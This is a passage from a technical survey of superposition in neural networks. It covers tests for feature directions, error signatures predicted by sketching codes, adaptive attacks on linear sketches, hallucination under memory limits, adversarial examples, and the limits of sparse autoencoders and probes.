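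Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of directions that might be features. Contrastive directions come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The other two kinds come from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, an optimization method that selects directions for their large effect on later layers. Controls included principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most, and differences between randomly paired activations.

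| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in all six models and for several choices of layer, threshold and measure of change. As the researchers rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

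The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions at p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a change along either direction alone to reach the threshold. If the directions had completely separate thresholds, it would have to be 41% larger. The true effect may be stronger if the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network built to remove noise from known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

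Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest two other explanations for their results. The resistance to small changes may be a general robustness that models learn for other reasons, or it may come from a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back toward the region where normal ones lie, without any fixed feature directions.

The contrastive experiment shows that some directions have a special role in the model's behavior, but it does not establish computation in superposition. It used 33 directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. A network with no more features than dimensions could also have a threshold for each feature, which would also give p > 2. Establishing computation in superposition would require showing that there are more such directions than dimensions and finding the neurons that correct the errors.

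The test is also an unreliable way to find features. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximize p often did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later described a test with Heimersheim on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Contrastive directions again had a special role, but directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token, did not. J-lens had seemed to work well in other respects, so the two researchers became less confident in both its directions and their own test.

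## The errors a sketching network would make, and whether models make them

Researchers can also test the sketching hypothesis by examining a model's errors. A network that answers queries from compressed features should make certain kinds of errors, at a rate that depends on which features are active and how many. Most errors have other possible causes, so the useful predictions are the ones that other explanations don't make.

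### Five signatures

A network that reads its features like a Bloom filter or a count-min sketch should report some absent features as present, but never miss a present one. A linear readout of overlapping directions should make both kinds of error. Testing for this difference requires comparing the error rate among absent features with the rate among present ones, because absent features are so numerous that raw counts can hide it. In the earlier random projection with 1,024 dimensions and 16 active features, absent and present features were about equally likely to be misread, but nearly all the errors were false positives.

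The errors should also differ in size. A Bloom filter makes rare but complete mistakes, while almost every reading of a random projection is slightly off. But a threshold after a linear readout removes the small errors and turns the few large ones into complete mistakes, so its output can look like a Bloom filter's. The two can be told apart by examining the readings before the threshold.

Errors should also become more frequent as more features are active, even if the added features are unrelated to the question. The increase is steep once interference approaches the threshold, as the earlier examples showed.

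Because the code is fixed after training, the same features should interfere with each other on every input. If two features' directions have an inner product of 0.1, then whenever one feature is active at strength 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading of the other. This shift is hard to see on a single input, because the other 15 active features add interference with a standard deviation of 0.12. But those features change from input to input, so averaging over 24 inputs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.025, and the shift becomes visible. In a Bloom filter, the repeated error depends on a set of items rather than a pair, since several stored items together cover the cells of an absent one.

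Finally, anyone who can choose inputs after seeing earlier outputs should be able to find combinations on which the network fails.

Each of these errors could have another cause:

| Error | Another possible cause | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features reported as present | A low threshold, learned because misses cost more in training | Readings before the threshold: one-sided errors for hashed cells, two-sided for a linear readout |
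| Rare, large errors | Unusual inputs that training hardly covered | Errors on familiar features, combined so that their codes cover the code of an absent one |
| More errors with more active features | Longer or harder inputs, or normalization, which shrinks every reading | Equal numbers of irrelevant features, chosen so that their overlaps with the queried feature either add up or cancel |
| The same pairs confused | Similar training contexts | The error rate after an edit that changes only the overlap between the two directions |
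| Failure on chosen inputs | Sensitive directions that a classifier has even without superposition | Attacks on networks with equal accuracy and width but different overlaps |

### Inputs chosen after seeing the outputs

The usual guarantees for sketches assume that inputs don't depend on the matrix, but feedback can make later inputs depend on it even without an attacker. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) mention a grocery store that uses a sketch to find its best-selling items and adjusts its stock accordingly, which affects later sales.

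A random projection that returns its readings is easy to attack. The attacker submits item j alone, asks for the size of entry i, and receives the overlap a_i · a_j. After trying every j, the attacker combines the 16 items that overlap most with item i. In the earlier example with 2,400 dimensions, this combination gave an absent feature a reading of 1.4.

Hardt and Woodruff proved that a sketch can fail even if it reveals only one bit per query. In their setting, Alice holds a matrix A with d rows and m columns, and Bob sends her vectors x. Alice sees only Ax. She must answer "short" if the length of x is at most 1 and "long" if it is at least B, and may answer either way in between. Bob proceeds as follows:

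1. He sends random vectors with normally distributed entries. Alice sees only the part of each vector that lies in the row space of A, the space that the rows span. She is therefore more likely to answer "long" when that part happens to be large.
2. He collects the vectors that she called long. On average they lean slightly toward the row space. The direction in which they extend furthest as a group, their top singular vector, lies almost entirely within it.
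3. He repeats this until he knows all but a few directions of the row space.
4. He sends vectors that avoid the directions he has found. If he knew the whole row space, he could send either the zero vector or a long vector that A maps to zero. Alice would see the same sketch in both cases.

This attack works against every matrix with up to m − O(log(mB)) rows, so compressing the vector even slightly makes the sketch vulnerable. It works whatever rule Alice uses, even if she has unlimited computation. Bob makes a number of queries polynomial in d and B, adapting them at most d times, and finds a distribution of inputs on which Alice is wrong with constant probability.

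The result extends to sparse recovery. A sketch needs a number of rows proportional to m, which is no real compression, to guarantee on adaptively chosen inputs that the reconstruction error stays within a constant factor of the length of x with its largest entry removed.

Bob's vectors are dense, however. A code that satisfies the worst-case condition of Garg and colleagues reads every vector with at most k active features correctly, so no sequence of such vectors can cause an error. The attack matters for a network if inputs can activate many features slightly at once, or if the network's code works only for typical combinations of features.

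Later work determined how many queries a sketch can safely answer. The simplest defense is to keep many independent sketches and use a fresh one for each query, so the number of safe queries grows in proportion to the total size. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) calls a sketch non-robust if it does no better than this. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method by Hassidim and colleagues that combines the answers of several sketches. It needs only about √t sketches for t queries, so the number of safe queries grows with the square of the total size.

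For estimating lengths, this is nearly the best possible. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) gives an attack that needs on the order of d² log d queries at constant accuracy. It works on any fixed matrix if the input has more than 40 times as many entries as the sketch, even if the person answering knows the attack and the distribution of each query. The attack ends with a batch of queries in which nearly half the answers are wrong, about the same as random guessing.

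Each query in this attack combines random noise with a signal whose strength affects the vector's length. The sketch can't fully separate the two, so accurate answers are also correlated with certain components of the noise. The attacker uses these correlations to find the harmful directions and puts more of the noise there, until the sketch can no longer distinguish a strong signal from a weak one. More accurate answers reveal more about these directions, and on the order of d queries are enough if the relative error must be as small as 1/√d.

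The bound also covers an idealized network in which one compressing layer stays fixed while researchers retrain the later layers for every new distribution of inputs. But Cohen and Stemmer's attacker can choose any input vector, while a person typing text into a language model has far less control over the model's activations. The theorem is also about estimating the length of a vector rather than the value of a feature.

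### False claims that look like facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a language model's memory for facts as a membership test like a Bloom filter's. They assume that the facts are a random subset of a much larger collection of plausible claims, so they follow no pattern and the model can only memorize them. All other claims in the collection count as false. The model gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1, with a loss of −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

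When facts are very rare among the claims, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, between the distribution of confidences for facts and the distribution for false claims. With b bits per fact, exactly one pattern of confidences is then optimal:

- every fact gets the same high confidence x*;
- a fraction q = 2^(−b) of the false claims get x* too;
- all other false claims get zero.

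If a model gives some false claims an intermediate confidence, such as 0.4, that it never gives to facts, then it already has enough information to identify those claims as false. Lowering their confidence to zero would reduce the loss without using more memory.

With two bits per fact, q is 25%. If facts and false claims have equal total weight in the loss, the best shared confidence is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. That is well calibrated for this weighting, since facts make up 80% of the weight among the claims that receive it. But if claims were drawn at random from the whole collection, nearly all those given a confidence of 0.8 would be false, because facts are so rare.

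No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also rejecting every fact. A model can be more cautious only by using its memory differently. According to Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no answers, by forgetting half the facts, a model with two bits per fact can reduce the share of false claims it accepts from 25% to 1.6%. Unless it rejects everything, a model would need unlimited memory to accept no false claims as the collection grows.

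The theorem assumes ideal training, random facts and a closed world in which the model has seen every true claim, but it doesn't assume a sketch. A list of short hashes, one for each fact, would also accept some false claims, even though it has no overlapping feature directions. Confident false claims are therefore evidence of compressed memory, but not specifically of superposition.

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings among all possible ones. Networks with about one parameter per string gave most false strings confidences near zero, but gave some confidences as high as those of the true strings. The networks stored about two bits per parameter. The difference between the confidence distributions for true and false strings was about 12% larger than the minimum for their error levels, whereas the ideal pattern would have matched that minimum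 exactly. Giving the true strings more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. Giving them little weight spread out both distributions, contrary to the ideal pattern.

A pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave similar results. Guo and Li fine-tuned it on 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers). The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes. In 12 runs, the difference between the distributions was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and it did not clearly differ between random numbers and ISBNs.

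These models learned from labeled examples of true and false strings, but chatbots mostly don't learn facts that way. A chatbot may also give false answers because it has never seen the relevant fact, or because its training rewarded guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers would help separate these causes. If the model already has lower confidence in false answers than in true ones, a penalty should remove false answers without removing many true ones. If limited memory is the cause, the model has the same confidence in false claims as in facts, and avoiding the false claims should also remove correct answers unless the model gets more memory. To test specifically for a sketch, researchers could check whether the model's high confidence in a false claim falls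 after it forgets the specific facts whose codes overlap with that claim's code.

### Combinations of concepts that models get wrong

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlap between concepts predicts which combinations a model gets wrong. They measured each concept separately, without running the model on the combination. Their method ranks pairs of concepts by the absolute cosine similarity of the two vectors.

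An ideal decoder could often read features correctly despite such overlaps, so this explanation depends on decoding being imperfect. If the difference between a readout vector and the ideal one has length at most η, the reading changes by at most η times the length of the activation vector. With 16 features of strength 1, that length is 4 if their directions are perpendicular and 16 if they all point the same way, which makes the possible error four times as large.

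The first experiment trained small transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, using between 4% and 80% of all commands for training. Networks that made a moderate number of mistakes got commands with greater overlap wrong more often. The correlations between overlap and success ranged from −0.04 to −0.28. In 11 of 13 settings, overlap was a better predictor of success than how often the concepts occurred, separately or together.

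Lu and colleagues tested how much the errors depend on a network's own code by comparing 75 networks trained on the same commands from different random starts. They predicted each network's errors from its own overlaps and from those of each of the other 74. When the predictors were ranked from worst to best, a network's own overlaps came 42nd on average, only slightly better than the 38th expected by chance. Most of the predictive information was therefore common to all the networks. This suggests that it came from the training data rather than from arbitrary collisions like those of a randomly chosen hash function, which fits the explanation based on similar contexts.

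Lu and colleagues tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, but Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78% of the combined questions. The correlation between overlap and success was −0.21, so overlap accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success. The correlation was about −0.86 when the questions were grouped into bins by overlap, but averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual questions.

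The result also depends on a preprocessing step. The activations formed clusters by type of question, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's mean. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18. They explain that even without it, greater overlap went with more errors within individual clusters, but differences between the clusters reversed the pattern when they were combined. However, they identified the clusters by looking at plots of the activations.

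Researchers took factual questions in ten languages other than English and compared the activations for the English version of each question with a set of directions typical of the other language. The correlation with success was negative for all ten languages, from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

This is evidence that geometry helps predict errors, but not that interference causes them. The vectors come from whole activations and may contain many features. The method also ignores the sign of the overlap, although positive and negative interference shift a reading in opposite directions. A direct test would change the overlap between two concepts inside a trained model, disturb the rest of its behavior as little as possible, and check whether errors on combinations of those concepts change.

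### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give the wrong answer, such as an altered photo of a truck that a model classifies as a car. Superposition may explain these errors, because a small change can slightly activate many features, and their interference can add up to a large error in the reading of one feature.

If a million features have random directions in 1,024 dimensions, an attacker who can adjust every feature can use a perturbation of length 0.02 to change a chosen reading by up to about 0.02 × √(1,000,000/1,024) ≈ 0.6. That is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, even though the typical change to any one feature is only 0.00002. With perpendicular directions, the reading would change by at most 0.02. The perturbation is dense, like Bob's queries, so a guarantee for sparse inputs does not cover it.

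Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed. Each perturbation was at most a tenth of the average input length.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more specific predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their small networks received several numbers as evidence for each class, compressed them linearly into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and had to name the class with the largest total. The most effective small perturbation for changing the answer from class b to class a is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_a − w_b), where W_e is the compressing matrix and w_a and w_b are the readout directions of the two classes. The perturbation therefore also changes the evidence for other classes whose directions overlap with w_a − w_b.

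Attacks found by following the network's gradient closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When correlations in the data made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks did. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

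The formula for the best perturbation holds for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition, so it doesn't establish superposition as the cause, as Shi and colleagues point out. The experiment with perpendicular directions is stronger evidence, but it changed both the overlaps and the ratio of dimensions to classes.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how strongly each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps in the output layer. For ten image classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. An attack can change only a few things in two dimensions, so part of the high correlation probably comes from the narrow layer itself. That layer also lowered accuracy on unaltered images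 from 89% to 59%.

The overlaps were similar across training runs and partly reflected the resemblance between classes such as "cat" and "dog". The networks should therefore confuse similar classes with or without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

If superposition were the main cause in general, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis found this in toy networks, according to Shi and colleagues. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results in image classifiers. The study used sparse autoencoders to estimate an effective number of features, which is high when activity is spread evenly over many features. Training against attacks increased this number on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and reduced it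 by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

This contradicts the simple prediction, but interference could still be a cause. The estimated number of features depends on how well the autoencoder recovers them, and it doesn't measure how much their directions overlap. A network could gain features and still become harder to attack if the overlaps that affect its answer shrank.

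## Recovering features from activations when the code is unknown

A researcher studying a trained network has only the activation vectors h = Wf and knows neither the feature directions W nor the feature strengths f. The guarantees of compressed sensing don't cover this case, because its decoders use W, which the designer of a sketch knows.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate two tasks. One is to recover f from h with a known W, and the other is to identify W from many examples of h. Without further assumptions, the second task has no unique answer. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

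Wf = (WM)(M⁻¹f)

so the directions WM and the features M⁻¹f fit every activation vector just as well as the true ones. Sparsity can break the tie, because most choices of M turn a sparse f into a vector with many nonzero entries. Choices that only reorder or rescale the features keep it sparse, so the order and scale of the features stay arbitrary.

### Identifying a code from examples

Suppose four features have directions in three-dimensional space, and exactly two are active on each input. Every activation vector then lies in one of six planes, one for each pair of features. The three planes that involve feature 1 all contain its direction, so they meet in a single line. The planes for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 also meet in a line, but no third plane passes through it unless the directions have a special arrangement. An observer who can tell the planes apart can therefore find all four directions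 by looking for lines where three planes meet. This requires each feature to appear with different partners. If feature 1 only ever appeared with feature 2, only one plane would contain its direction, and that plane alone wouldn't be enough to identify it.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a general theorem of this kind by Hillar and Sommer. If the data are sparse and varied enough, and W never maps two different sparse vectors to the same activation, the directions are unique up to order and scale. But uniqueness doesn't give us a practical way to find them. With 16 active features out of a million, there are about 2^275 subspaces instead of the six planes.

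The classical procedure, sparse coding, alternates between estimating sparse feature values from the current guess at the directions and adjusting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error given those values. It can settle on wrong directions that neither step improves.

Some hashed codes can be recovered faster. Murray and Tanner (2020), in *Encoder blind combinatorial compressed sensing*, study sketches in which every item adds its value to a few cells, but the observer doesn't know which. Suppose feature A, with strength 0.7, uses cells 1, 4, 6 and 9, and feature B, with strength 0.4, uses cells 2, 4, 7 and 8. The sketch contains 0.7 three times, 0.4 three times, and 1.1 once, in cell 4, which they share. Repeated values often belong to single features, so the observer infers that one feature uses cells 1, 6 and 9. If a later sketch has the same new value in cells 4, 6 and 9, the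 overlap suggests the same feature, and merging the two sets gives its whole code.

Murray and Tanner prove that their algorithm recovers the matrix and all the values with high probability. It needs on the order of (m/k) log² m sketches, and at least m/k are needed for every feature to appear. They design the matrix so that codes overlap little, draw the active features uniformly at random, and require that different subsets of the active values never have the same sum. The method fails on features that are only present or absent, because every cell with a single feature then holds a 1.

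### The sparse autoencoder's single step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the first step of sparse coding with a small neural network. Its encoder and decoder compute

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c) and ĥ = Dz + b

The entries of z are the latents, and each column of D is an estimate of one feature's direction. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimize the average of

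‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the k largest latents.

Each latent in a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on h through a single inner product, followed by a ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that an increasing activation function can't raise the worst-case limits on linear readouts, so Vompa classes standard SAEs with the linear decoders. TopK SAEs compare latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold, but still rank them by their linear readings.

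Some features may therefore be present in the vector even though the encoder can't recover them. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, sparse recovery began to work at a width of about 2k ln(m/k), where k of the m features are active. If the same factor holds at a larger scale, recovering 16 active features out of a million takes about 350 dimensions, whereas reading them linearly takes about 2,100 even for typical inputs. At widths in between, a one-step encoder would miss active features or report absent ones, errors that a better decoder would avoid. For example, with 100 of a million features active and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 690 absent features would have linear readings above 0.5.

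The network may be able to use features that an SAE fails to recover, even though the neurons of the next layer also take one inner product each. A layer that reads a few hundred features can tolerate an error rate that would produce too many errors in a list of a million, and the network may also refine its estimates over several layers.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and reads each feature along its decoder direction. It shows that the true directions minimize the training loss when they form opposite pairs or polygons. Even with these directions, the SAE can misread the features' strengths. If two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions, the SAE reads the first as 0.2 and the second as 0. A third feature with its own dimension and a strength of 0.5 then looks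 like the strongest of the three, although it is the weakest.

As in the pentagon example, no decoder could avoid this error, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together. In that limit, the solution is also unique if there are as many latents as features.

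### Decoding in several steps

An encoder that works in several steps can correct for interference. Let w_1 and w_2 be perpendicular, let w_3 have an inner product of 0.6 with each, and let features 1 and 2 be active with strengths of 1 and 0.5. The linear readings are 1, 0.5 and 0.9, so TopK with k = 2 chooses features 1 and 3. Matching pursuit first chooses only feature 1, which has the largest reading, and subtracts its contribution from the vector. The readings of what remains are 0, 0.5 and 0.3, so it correctly chooses feature 2 next.

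If both features have a strength of 1, however, feature 3 has a reading of 1.2 and matching pursuit chooses it first. The method works best when some features are much stronger than others. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds matching pursuit into an autoencoder called MP-SAE, and acknowledges that such a greedy method may be brittle under extreme noise. In small experiments on images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that MP-SAE overcomes the difficulty one-step encoders have with strongly overlapping directions.

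Vompa's IHT-SAE uses iterative hard thresholding instead. It starts from the TopK estimate, rebuilds the activation vector, and computes the residual, the part still unexplained. It then adjusts all the latents at once, according to how well their directions match the residual, and again keeps the k largest. It can therefore drop a feature it chose earlier. The number of steps doesn't depend on k, whereas matching pursuit ideally takes one step per active feature.

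Vompa trained these encoders, with at most 32 active latents, on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of variance each SAE explained and how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen, variance explained | Qwen, added loss |
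|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.9% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 refinements | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.9% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 refinements | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.9% | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 refinements | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.041 |

MP-SAE reduced the added loss by more than half on both models. IHT-SAE did nearly as well on CLIP, but on Qwen it gave no clear benefit with four refinements and did worse than TopK with more. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong latents in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract first. Those latents probably also account for most of the variance, which would explain why the encoders score nearly the same on the second measure on Qwen.

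The iterative encoders use more computation per vector than TopK, so the comparison doesn't show whether their better reconstruction comes from the method or from the extra computation. Better reconstruction also doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own features.

### When the directions are wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether better decoding would be enough. They generated sparse features, compressed them linearly, and kept certain combinations out of the training data. For example, training might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. A classifier had to predict whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5. During training, it could use feature 2 as a partial substitute for feature 1, but that shortcut failed on the test pairs.

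FISTA, an algorithm that solves for the sparse features of each vector separately, classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly when given the true directions. This held even with 10,000 features, so the compressed vectors still contained the information. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over a linear classifier on the raw activations, and more training data didn't close their gap.

The researchers then kept an SAE's learned directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely improved recovery, because many of the directions were wrong. So the one-step encoder can't fully explain the poor recovery. It may have contributed to the wrong directions, though, because training fits the encoder and decoder together.

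Classical sparse coding, which alternates FISTA with updates to the directions, did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on new combinations in cases where the linear classifier reached 83%. At 5,000 features, the directions it learned were also poor, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true ones.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, classical sparse coding averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the smaller Pythia-70M, all three were within 0.2 points of each other. These tasks don't involve new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data.

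### Scores that near-random directions can match

Researchers usually judge an SAE by indirect measures, such as how well it reconstructs activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined what such measures establish in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first tested four types of SAE on synthetic activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average.

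When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the directions and the other three types found almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. All four still explained 71% of the variance.

TopK succeeded with equally common features even though the layer had only about half the 200 or so dimensions needed to recover all the values by the 2k ln(m/k) rule. The directions of a code can apparently be learned from many examples even when its values are hard to recover from a single vector.

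For real activations, nobody has the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues instead restricted what an SAE could learn. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
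| How well short descriptions predict latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs could still have learned a good deal about real features, even with "near-random" directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have one of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, far above the chance overlaps of around 0.02 in this layer. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Concept detection still matched the fully trained SAE at one setting, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will fit any concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs.

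### Comparing two networks

An unknown code also makes it hard to tell whether two networks have learned the same features. A standard method, representational similarity analysis, computes the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, then checks whether these products are correlated between the two networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the codes.

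For inputs with features f and f′, the inner product is the sum of f_i f′_j (w_i · w_j) over all i and j. If all directions have length one, the terms with i = j are the same in both networks. The rest are interference, which is unrelated in two independent random codes. There are m terms of the first kind, with weight 1, and about m² of the second, with an average squared weight of 1/d. The expected similarity is therefore about

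m/(m + m²/d) = d/(d + m)

Two networks that represent the same 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions score only 0.09. Networks that share only some of their features can even score higher than networks that share all of them. By the same calculation, two networks with the same 10,000 features in 500 dimensions score about 0.05, while two that share only half of their 10,000 features but have 2,000 dimensions each score about 0.08.

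In simulations, SAEs trained without access to the true features restored much of the lost similarity. For the image models CLIP and DINO, one model's SAE latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But these SAEs were trained jointly, with each model's latents also used to reconstruct the other model's activations. This would improve these predictions whether or not the latents were true features.

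### What a hashed code would change

None of these experiments trained an autoencoder on a code like the one in Gibson's network, which adds binary codes and then caps every cell. The expected effects below are therefore inferences from how each method works.

Before the cap, the vector is an ordinary linear sketch, and a one-step encoder would read a feature by averaging its cells. Averaging would produce many false entries that taking the minimum avoids, as in the count-min sketch. Matching pursuit could subtract one code at a time. Murray and Tanner's method could work if the strengths varied enough and the codes overlapped little.

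After the cap, one ReLU with a suitable bias can check whether all of a feature's cells are full, so a one-step encoder could read the code as well as a Bloom filter query does. Training might not find this encoder, because the decoder adds codes together, while a capped cell has the same value however many codes share it. At the best density for a Bloom filter, where half of the cells are full, even the correct latents with the best fixed scale and offset would explain only about 69% of the variance, and latents that don't correspond to features might explain more. The other two methods would also have trouble, because subtracting one code would empty cells that other features share, and the repeated values that identify single features would be gone.

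Comparisons between networks could also overstate their similarity. In a binary code, the values in all cells tend to rise with the total strength of the active features, whatever those features are. If that total varies between inputs, two uncapped hashed codes could look similar even when they store different features.

An observer could look for such a code by checking whether the entries of each decoder direction fall into a high and a low group, as the weights in Gibson's network did. This would work only if the coordinates of the activation vector were the cells themselves, because a rotation would hide the pattern.

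### What autoencoders can still do

Autoencoders recover features under favorable conditions. TopK's result on equally common features is one example. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations follow a certain statistical model. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet those conditions.

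Sparse codes can also be easier for people to understand. Klindt and colleagues describe an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups came from the dimensions of ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes. But the near-random SAEs show that a latent can have a clear description without being one of the model's features.

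According to Shi and colleagues, recovered features have been useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. Detecting a property requires only one latent that tracks it reliably, even if the rest of the dictionary is wrong. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the output, may also tolerate errors. For example, if the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true one, adding a unit vector along it moves the activation 0.8 in the true direction and 0.6 in an unintended direction perpendicular to it.

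## Telling which recovered features drive behavior

Even a correctly recovered feature may not affect a model's behavior. An activation vector holds everything that earlier layers wrote, and an observer can also read many combinations of those features that no later layer uses. A feature affects the output only if later weights respond to it and that response still has an effect at the final layer.

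### What untrained layers make readable

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer of random ReLU neurons makes the AND of every pair of its input features readable. Every weight comes independently from a normal distribution, and the neurons have no bias. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, an observer takes the average output of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the average output of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

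Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If only feature 1 is active, both groups average 0.40, because the weight for feature 2 has no effect, and the reading is zero. If both features are active, weights of the same sign add and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading of about 1 when both features are active and about 0 otherwise. With 4,096 neurons, the reading has a standard deviation of only about 0.04 when one of the two features is active. Other active features shrink the difference between the groups and add noise, so they require more neurons.

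XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present, equals f_1 + f_2 − 2(f_1 AND f_2), so it is readable if the AND and both features are. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain the puzzling finding by Marks (2024) that linear probes can detect the XOR of arbitrary concepts in language models. The models may not use these XORs.

Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the probe's success depends on training. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which a probe on an untrained chess model scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights, which are partly predictable from the move number. Even information that depends on training may go unused. In a study by Braun and colleagues (2024), also described in the survey, 593 of an SAE's latents clustered around the direction of highest variance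 in a language model's activations. Replacing the component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output, except at the first token.

Conversely, a network may use a feature even if a probe can't read it accurately. As compressed learning shows, a later layer can combine evidence from many features without being able to recover any one of them.

### Writing a feature and reading it

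Most examples so far have read each feature along its own direction. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's writing vector, a_i, which is added to the activations, from its reading vector, b_i, which is used to read the feature back. In their example, the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but each feature can still be read perfectly if its reading vector is perpendicular to the other's writing vector.

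For instance, let

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8)

b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25)

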